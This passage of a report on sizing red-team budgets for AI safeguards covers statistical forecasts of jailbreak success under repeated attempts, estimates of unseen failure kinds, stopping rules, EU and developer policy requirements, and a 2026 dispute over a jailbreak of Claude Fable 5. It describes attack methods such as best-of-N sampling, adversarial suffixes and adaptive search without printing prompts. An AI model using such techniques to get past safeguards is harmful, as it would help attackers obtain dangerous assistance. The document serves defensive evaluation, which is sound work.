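3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. This gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a for the riskiest of n prompts, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

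The solved formula in the paper has the wrong sign on b. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare maxima such as record floods.

Under this method, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same ratio with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 10⁻⁶ chance of working, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the riskiest in 10,000 should have an exponent of about −2.67, or about one chance in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 should have about one chance in 60.

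Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. A developer should worry most about forecasts that are too low, which the simpler method produced 72% of the time and the extreme-value method 34% of the time.

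A factor of 50 is a large error, though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of the tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's internal probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

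The method assumes that the attacker's prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the model's replies. It also works best for a developer with access to the model's internal probabilities. An outside team would have to send each prompt to the model repeatedly and need about a million answers to see a one-in-a-million event once.

### Projecting repeated attempts

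An attacker can also send random variations of a single request until one works, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. The share of requests that succeed rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because the easy requests soon succeed and only the hard ones remain. If a request has a chance θ of success on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N attempts is the average of this chance over all requests, since θ varies between them.

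Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The surviving share then falls as a power law, N^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. Given the success rate after n attempts, the projection for N attempts is

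success(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − success(n)] × (n/N)^α

Suppose a red team breaks 70% of requests with 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. The formula predicts 88% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 10,000. A smaller α means slower progress. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

In one study, researchers made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and projected the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, using three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. The projections missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate missed by 12.04 points. It errs because it assigns a zero chance of success to any request with no observed successes. A request with a true rate of one in 500 will probably show no success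 in 100 attempts, but has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

The projections also matter when comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than suffixes written by a specially trained model, but did better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. A red team that tried each attack only once would have wrongly chosen the suffixes to represent a persistent attacker.

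The estimate depends heavily on how the team fits the curve. Teams usually draw a straight line through success rates on a logarithmic plot, but Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the plot aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and small samples may not reach the range where the power law holds. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each request, as Feng and colleagues do.

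They also give more attempts to the hardest requests, since those determine what happens at large budgets. For a simple estimator, they show that the best number of attempts for a request with success rate p is proportional to

√[p(1 − p)^(2k−1)]

where k is the number of attempts the attacker will make. This is largest when p = 1/(2k). A team forecasting 1,000 attempts should therefore concentrate on requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries. It doesn't know these rates in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues always try next whichever request has the fewest successes so far.

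Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In tests on small open-weight models, the exponent kept rising with more attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A power law with a fixed exponent would therefore understate what a persistent attacker achieves. Biroli instead gives each request a barrier E, the negative logarithm of its success rate per attempt, and assumes that the barriers follow a bell curve. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then the average of exp(−N e^(−E)).

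Biroli fitted this model to 100 variations of each request and projected to 10,000. On two models, the projected surviving share was typically off by about 23%, compared with 66% and 95% for Feng and colleagues' method. However, the fit used 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as the predicted attack would need. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but this test would not have saved a red team any money.

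The disagreement matters less to a developer who only wants to know the overall success rate. If a method predicts that 0.2% of requests will survive and the true figure is 0.1%, it is wrong by a factor of two but by only a tenth of a percentage point. The difference matters more if the few surviving requests are the most dangerous.

Biroli also shows how a small set of requests can distort the curve. Once all but one of 400 requests have been broken many times, the curve reflects only the last one and drops much faster than before. An evaluator could mistake this for a change in the model's behavior. Errors by the judge can also distort the results. When a person checked a sample of one model's answers, only 14% of those the main automated judge had flagged were harmful. A projection from such labels may correctly predict what the judge will flag but greatly overstate how often an attacker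 gets real help.

### Counting new kinds of failure

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that ecologists had already worked on this problem. Testers want to know how many kinds of program behaviour they haven't seen, much as an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species are left to find. In both cases, the rare kinds already found help estimate how many are still missing.

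The basic estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is simple. If n tests have turned up f₁ kinds of failure exactly once, the chance that the next test finds a new kind is about

f₁ / n

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 automated attempts and finds 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Unlike the rule of three, this estimate works when the team has already found failures.

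The Good-Turing estimate can also help when the team has found no harmful behaviour, if the team counts all kinds of behaviour. The estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n attempts. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of seeing any new kind of behaviour is then an upper bound on the chance of seeing a harmful one. But for independent attempts, the rule of three usually gives a tighter bound, 3/n, because f₁ is often well above 3.

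Ecologists also estimate how many kinds remain. If f₂ kinds have appeared exactly twice, the number still unseen is at least about f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂), and m further tests should find about

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

of them. If six kinds appeared twice in the example, about 12 remain, and another 10,000 attempts should find seven or eight. Ecologists usually advise against projecting beyond about twice the original sample, which is far short of the hundredfold jumps that Biroli and Jones and colleagues attempt.

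Böhme checked the estimates by fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found fairly low bias and good precision. But modern fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so they don't sample at random as the formulas assume. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research showing that standard methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. In other work it cites, correcting for the learning cut the average error in predicting the time to reach a target by 35% to 77%. An adaptive red team has the same problem, because each success changes what it tries next.

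Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that f₁/n from a fuzzer gives the chance that the fuzzer finds something new, and that estimating the chance for a user requires a sample of users. Likewise, f₁/n from a red team gives the chance that the team's own next attempt finds something new, and it applies to an attacker only if the attacker works in a similar way.

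The "upper bound" in their title holds only on average. In one of their simulations with 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs a reliable limit should add a margin for chance.

A further difficulty is that testers look at their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good. This makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic, because a lucky run can end the test early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

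1 + λ(u − X)

where X is 1 if the test found a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or higher, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has $20, however often it has looked.

With a limit of 10% and the largest bet, each test without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and 32 such tests in a row are enough. A new failure leaves the gambler with a tenth of the money, and it takes 25 clean tests to recover the loss. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that many early failures don't permanently ruin the gambler.

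Li and colleagues applied the method to records of real coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to reach 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. With an automated judge and spot checks by a perfect labeller, they needed only 896 labels from the perfect labeller but 8,943 sessions. These numbers are high for a limit as loose as 10%, and they would be far higher for a one-in-a-million catastrophe. The guarantee also requires test tasks that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, and developers rarely know how attackers' requests will differ.

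### What breaks a projection

All these methods assume that an attacker with a larger budget does more of what the red team did, so their estimates don't cover new kinds of attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini. If it had failed 100,000 times, it would have given a very low upper bound on the success rate, yet an adaptive search succeeded within a few dozen queries.

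A developer can allow for this by estimating the chance of a new method separately. If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a technique that works within the attacker's budget, the attacker's chance of success is at least 10%. More failed attempts with the old techniques will not lower that minimum. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new method precisely, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

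Correlated attempts cause a less obvious error. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. Suppose a red team's 3,000 failures consist of 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters:

effective attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 attempts give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the rewordings in each cluster all succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts give only as much information as 30 independent ones.

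Defenders can also lower an attacker's chance of success during an attack. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and account bans limit the attacker to 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the chance of at least one success falls from nearly 100% to 63%. Patches can lower the success rate of each attempt, so a projection that ignores them may overstate the risk. But an attacker who practises on an open-weight model faces neither bans nor patches until they try the attack on the real target.

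A patch also makes earlier test results less useful. If the developer changes a filter after 400,000 of 585,000 clean attempts, the team can't just continue the count, because the new filter might block fewer attacks of some kinds. The team would have to either show that the change could only have made the system stricter or start again.

The projections for repeated attempts don't apply to longer agent runs, because success rises with extra tokens along a different curve, which is measured separately. It is also unclear whether any of these projections would hold for a state attacker, which can develop new methods as well as make more attempts.

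### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when new findings stop appearing, but this may show only that the team has exhausted one method. For fuzzing, *PrescientFuzz* (2024) suggests checking how much code the fuzzer could still reach but hasn't. If a lot remains, it may be worth continuing even though progress has stalled. A red team can similarly list attack types, languages and kinds of harm, and check which it hasn't tried. If it has tried only English prompts in single messages, a lack of new findings is a reason to try something else.

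Cost per new finding is a better guide. In the earlier example, 10,000 further attempts at 3 cents each cost $300 and should find seven or eight new kinds of failure, at about $40 each. For the 10,000 after that, the formula predicts fewer than three, at about $110 each, though this prediction is beyond the range that ecologists trust. The team could stop when finding the next failure would cost more than fixing it is worth. Böhme criticised Google's fuzzing service for giving every project roughly the same time, when some stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days.

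This rule works for a developer who will fix whatever turns up. When the choice is whether to release, further testing is valuable only if it could change that choice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its safeguards have a serious flaw. Releasing the model with the flaw would cause $40 million of harm, while delaying release to rebuild the safeguards would cost $6 million and remove any such flaw. Without more testing, the expected harm from release is $4 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the developer would release.

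Suppose a test has a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. There is a 6% chance that the test finds it, in which case the developer delays and saves $34 million, so the test is worth about $2 million. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 4.3%. A second test with a 30% chance of finding what the first one missed is then worth about $430,000, so the developer should skip it if it costs $500,000.

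The test has no value for this decision if the developer would release the model whatever the result. The calculation also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A developer that counts only its own, say $4 million of the $40 million, would never accept a $6 million delay to avoid them, so it would see no reason to test.

### Dividing one budget between two threats

The same reasoning applies to dividing a budget. Suppose a developer has $300,000 to test safeguards against two threats, ordinary cybercrime and biological weapons. For each threat, let V be the chance of a serious flaw multiplied by the harm that finding it would avoid. Let c be the spending that gives a 63% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If each extra dollar finds a constant share of what remains, spending x avoids an expected harm of

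V × (1 − e^(−x/c))

and the next dollar avoids (V/c) × e^(−x/c). The developer should always spend the next dollar where this is higher.

| | Cybercrime | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | 1% |
| Harm avoided by finding it | $10 million | $400 million |
| V | $2 million | $4 million |
| c | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm avoided by the first dollar | $40 | $20 |
| Best share of the $300,000 | $88,000 | $212,000 |
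| Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | 83% | 65% |

The developer spends the first $35,000 on cybercrime, where testing is cheap and flaws are likely. By then the return has fallen to $20 of avoided harm per dollar, and the developer splits the rest, spending four dollars on biology for each dollar on cybercrime. This avoids about $4.3 million of expected harm, compared with $4 million for an even split and $3.1 million for spending everything on biology.

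The last dollar spent still avoids about $7 of harm, so the budget is too small. The developer should increase it to about $780,000 in total, where the last dollar would avoid only $1 of harm.

The 1% is the least certain number in the table. If it were 0.1%, the best split would be $180,000 for cybercrime and $120,000 for biology. The developer should repeat the calculation with several values for it. The developer can also spend a small part of the budget on a trial of each threat, which would improve its estimate of c but not of the harm.

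Forecasts can also help in choosing between methods, though only modestly so far. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

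A developer short of money may be tempted to drop the most expensive tests. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this for capability tests, where doubling the length of a task roughly doubles its cost. When evaluators dropped the hardest tasks and judged models by a weighted score, they noticed dangerous ability late or not at all. The delay disappeared when they fitted a curve of success against task length and extended it to the missing tasks. However, the simulated models were designed to follow that kind of curve, so the method was bound to do well, whereas a real model might improve suddenly on long tasks.

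*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an earlier theoretical model and recommends balancing tests for the most severe dangers with tests just above what current models can do. The tests near the current level track steady progress, and those for severe dangers limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. This gives the developer with $300,000 a reason to keep some tests for biological weapons even if the calculation favours cybercrime.

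## What rules and developers' policies require

A developer that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early. Regulators could correct this by requiring a certain amount of red teaming, and developers could commit to an amount in their own policies. In practice, most such rules and policies call for developers to match realistic attackers but don't specify how many hours, tokens or people that takes.

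### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will assume that signatories who follow the code comply with the Act. CSET calls this a strong incentive to sign. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

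An appendix on model evaluations covers most of the resources that a red team needs.

| Resource | What the developer must provide | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art techniques that at least match what the relevant misusers could do | None |
| Compute | An "adequate" budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | None |
| Staff | "Adequate" staffing, with both technical and subject expertise | A PhD or three years' relevant work, as examples of qualifications |
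| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and internal signals where appropriate | None |

The Code therefore requires something close to a matched budget but doesn't specify one. Its glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". The nearest thing to a minimum is the 20 business days, in which four testers would work 640 hours. To match ten criminals working about 5,000 hours in total, the testers would have to accomplish as much in one hour as the criminals do in nearly eight. If the testers spent half their time building and debugging the tests, each remaining hour would have to match about 16.

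The developer also writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers it has to match. A scenario about a lone hobbyist might call for a red-team budget of $1,000, and one about a criminal group might call for $1 million. The developer must use state-of-the-art techniques even when the attacker is weak, which limits how much it can reduce testing by choosing weak attackers. But a team could meet this requirement with a single afternoon of testing.

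How thoroughly a developer must test its safeguards depends on how much it relies on them. A company that concedes its model could help someone build a weapon, and relies on its filters to justify releasing it, must test those filters much more thoroughly than a company whose model lacks that ability.

Developers must also bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate time, access and other resources. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers who do hire evaluators can rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, which might mean nobody else ever checks.

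The Code does give figures for one kind of attacker. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This nearly matches RAND's OC3. However, the definition is part of the Code's security rules, which cover threats such as the theft of model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that developers have to specify the threat actors in this part of their work. Developers therefore know roughly what resources to expect from someone trying to steal the model, but they get no such figure for someone who opens an account and tries to jailbreak it.

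A developer can partly make up for a small test by setting a wider safety margin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must set safety margins that allow for under-elicitation, the chance that testers did not bring out everything the model can do. A company that tested for a week should then hold its model to a stricter limit than one that tested for three months, though the Code has no formula for how much stricter.

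The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It doesn't seem to have publicly ruled on whether any developer's test budget was adequate, so it is still unclear what counts as adequate. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Attackers in developers' own policies

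METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' policies share, meaning that the companies intend to run evaluations that don't underestimate what their models can do. The policies differ more in the attackers they describe.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer should be able to argue that its model is safe against stronger attackers as the model's abilities become more dangerous.

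| Ability of the model | Attackers the developer should consider |
|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons of this kind | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as AI itself | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

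The recommendation for the last ability therefore explicitly covers states. But the table gives Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because of a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down for safety while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead.

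An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 from May 2025, required researchers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results out of a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to test versions without safety training and consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that an attacker could use. The current policy has no comparable passage. It commits the company to "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is risky.

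The 2025 version was also clearer about whom it left out. Its standard for protecting weights excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what such groups could already do. That may well be right for a state with its own weapons scientists, but confirming it would require a capability test strong enough to show how much the model helps experts as well as novices.

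Anthropic's most concrete current goal for red teaming is to improve its internal team until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. This is a better target than a number of hours because it measures results, which money alone won't achieve. But bounty participants are an imperfect stand-in for a skilled attacker, since outside experts have found universal jailbreaks that a large bounty missed. Anthropic also describes the roadmap that includes this goal as a set of public goals, not hard commitments.

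OpenAI's April 2025 framework is closer to a matched budget. It aims for evaluations that approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. Its High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, so that adversary is weak, although OpenAI assumed an attacker with far more resources when it tested gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons at help for actors with low to medium resources, which in effect leaves out the strongest states. Neither company commits to a number of hours, tokens or testers.

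### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that only three of seven leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Since then, reports on new models have included more results from outside testers, but they still rarely describe how much effort the testing took.

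Claude Fable 5 is a typical case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the red teaming of the model's safeguards at "thousands of hours in total", which could mean 2,000 hours or 9,000. If it was 2,000, each tester's hour would have to be worth 2.5 hours of the ten criminals' work to match their effort. If it was 9,000, the testers would have worked more hours than the criminals and would need no advantage in skill or access to match them. To match an OC4 operation's 200,000 hours, each tester's hour would have to be worth between 22 and 100 hours of the operation's work.

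The total also doesn't show how the hours were divided among testers. A thousand testers with three hours each would probably find far less than ten experts with 300 hours each, since the complete jailbreaks of Anthropic's later filters took much longer than three hours to find.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra discloses even less, and some of the most useful figures come from outside testers such as UK AISI.

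Anthropic's current policy is unlikely to change this. It requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the company's evaluations, their results and the safeguards in place. The reports don't have to include what the tests cost or who carried them out. Outside reviewers will judge whether some of these reports contain enough information to assess the risks, and they could reasonably ask for these details.

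### The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5

US rules are less specific than the EU's. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic, which endorsed the law, points out that it leaves them flexibility in how they do so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on the misuse of AI models, which advises developers to profile likely attackers and their resources.

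When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, no published US standard stated how much effort a jailbreak should take. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners.

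Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It said in a statement that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the jailbreak report and said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, largely agreed. In comments quoted by Willison, she argued that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

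Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. Its later account, on June 30, was slightly less favourable to the company because it also acknowledged exploit code, though Anthropic still called the work routine and defensive. But Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk in its published list of what its filters should block. The bypass therefore seems to have been at least a borderline case of what the safeguards were meant to prevent, even if weaker models could write the same code.

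The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the government had restricted a model whose defences its own testers rated highly. This may be because CAISI was judging how hard the safeguards were to break in general, while the government issued the order in response to a single break.

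The episode led to more government testing. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that this shouldn't become the long-term default. In early July the White House was reportedly speeding up work on standards for approving models, with central roles for CAISI and the National Security Agency. If some of their tests are classified, outsiders won't learn the budgets for those tests.

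### Grading a jailbreak by how hard it is to find

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and adds up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different attacks it works for;
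- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The draft scale scores discoverability and ease of weaponization separately, which separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of reusing it. A technique that takes an expert three months to find but works for anyone who pastes it in would score 0 for discoverability and high for ease of weaponization.

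If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they lacked, so it would presumably also rate 0. Anthropic lost three weeks of sales over the bypass and is helping to write the scale, which is a reason for someone other than developers to do the scoring. It isn't a reason to reject the scale, since measuring the gain over existing tools is sensible and Amazon is one of the partners.

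Discoverability is the score most closely tied to red-team effort, but its definition is flawed. A jailbreak scores 0 if it requires months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in two days and reports privately could therefore score 0, even though any competent attacker might find it just as quickly. The draft gives the highest score to techniques so easy to find that they are effectively public, but many will fall between the two extremes.

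Even without that flaw, the score for how hard a jailbreak is to discover depends on who searched for it. A developer that had run only a random search through known tricks might conclude that a jailbreak is very hard to discover, even though an expert could find it in an afternoon. Developers should therefore report the finder's hours, experience and access alongside the score. They should also specify which kind of attacker the score applies to, because needing months of specialist work would stop a hobbyist but not an intelligence service.

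Reviewers can set the overall rating above the calculated level but not below it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

### Fixed minimums or the evaluators' judgement

The main argument for a fixed minimum is that a regulator can check it. A regulator can confirm that a developer used 50 million tokens per attempt, but whether that amount was "adequate" is a matter of opinion. A minimum would also protect careful developers from being undercut. Anthropic argues that if others race ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The same is true of test budgets, because a company that spends three months on red teaming loses sales to a rival that spends two weeks.

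Developers also sometimes skip steps that a simple checklist would include. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts or reason step by step. It judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, but these techniques require few resources, and Anthropic omitted them despite having a written policy on evaluations.

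The argument against minimums is that they go out of date and can distort the work. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a minimum of 1% of compute for elicitation. If that meant training compute, evaluators would have had $1 million for elicitation on a model that cost $100 million to train, about what an OC3 attacker could spend. On a $5 million model they would have had only $50,000, although the attacker could still spend about $1 million. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the minimum with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods may become outdated as research advances.

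Token caps become outdated even faster. A minimum of 10 million tokens per attempt would have seemed generous in 2025 but was too low for the newest models by March 2026.

Anthropic's experience shows that fixed deadlines can make tests worse. Its first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often rather than well. It once finished a round three days late because the team was still improving its elicitation, and said the delay led to better evaluations. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

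The right amount of red teaming also depends on a developer's other defences. The 2025 policy did not set a number of red-team hours, on the grounds that a pass mark should reflect how well the company monitors use and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. This is reasonable because a jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if the developer will detect and block it within a day. But a developer could use the same argument to justify a small test, unless it has to show that its monitoring works.

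The two approaches suit different parts of a test. Some steps take little effort and are nearly always worthwhile, such as using a helpful-only model for capability tests, allowing repeated attempts, and publishing the hours and tokens spent. Regulators could require these of everyone without much risk of distorting the work. For the overall budget, a stopping rule would stay useful longer than a fixed number. Regulators could require evaluators to raise the budget until the results stop improving or the budget reaches what the named attacker could spend, and to publish the curve of results against budget in either case.

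The EU could adopt such a rule without rewriting its Code, because the chairs who drafted it want the Commission's AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. Only 5 to 15 companies are in scope, so the office could also examine each developer's choice of attacker and budget.

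## Whether limited budgets understate the risk from states

Developers mostly choose to test against attackers weaker than the strongest states, so it is unclear how much more a state could do than the red team did. That depends partly on how the state gets access to the model. A foreign intelligence service can open an account like anyone else or try to steal the weights.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match states, which have far more resources and specialised expertise. The size of any shortfall is unknown, because the upper limit of a state's abilities is classified and public information supports only limited guesses. A developer can estimate how many more hours of testing it needs to match a gang of ten, but it doesn't know what total to aim for with a state.

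Secret methods could matter more than money. In one early test that the paper cites, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With a better agent program built by another group, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Newer models depend less on such programs, so a jump that large is less likely today. But a state that secretly made a similar improvement would be ahead of every evaluator without their knowing it.

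The public record is a poor guide to what states can do. When RAND listed ways to steal model weights, it included a few advanced methods for which there was no public evidence, only testimony from several experts that states had used them. If most well-resourced state attacks never become public, as many of RAND's experts believe, a red team that copies the known cases is probably copying the less careful ones.

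*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda that drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, found no general standard for red-teaming against OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). These leaders ranked writing specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but not in their top ten for importance. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND asked its reviewers to look for this kind of bias. The missing standard is still a problem, because two firms could both advertise an OC5 test and do very different work.

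### Tools the state has already paid for

RAND's budget for each class covers only the added cost of one more operation. That is far below the full cost of what the operation uses, because a state reuses its tools and trained staff.

Suppose a state spends $5 million finding a way into a common type of server, after which each use costs $50,000. A red team with $50,000 has as much as the state will spend on its next operation, but it can't carry out the same attack. It would need about $5.05 million, roughly a hundred times as much, to develop the method and use it once. Each use puts the method at risk, because a victim who notices the attack may get the flaw fixed for everyone. A state will therefore save its best methods for important targets, but a leading AI developer is probably one of them.

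The developer could spare the red team from building the tool by giving them the access it would have gained, such as control of one employee's laptop. Tests of banks use this method, called a "leg-up". It costs thousands of dollars instead of millions and still shows whether the inner defences hold.

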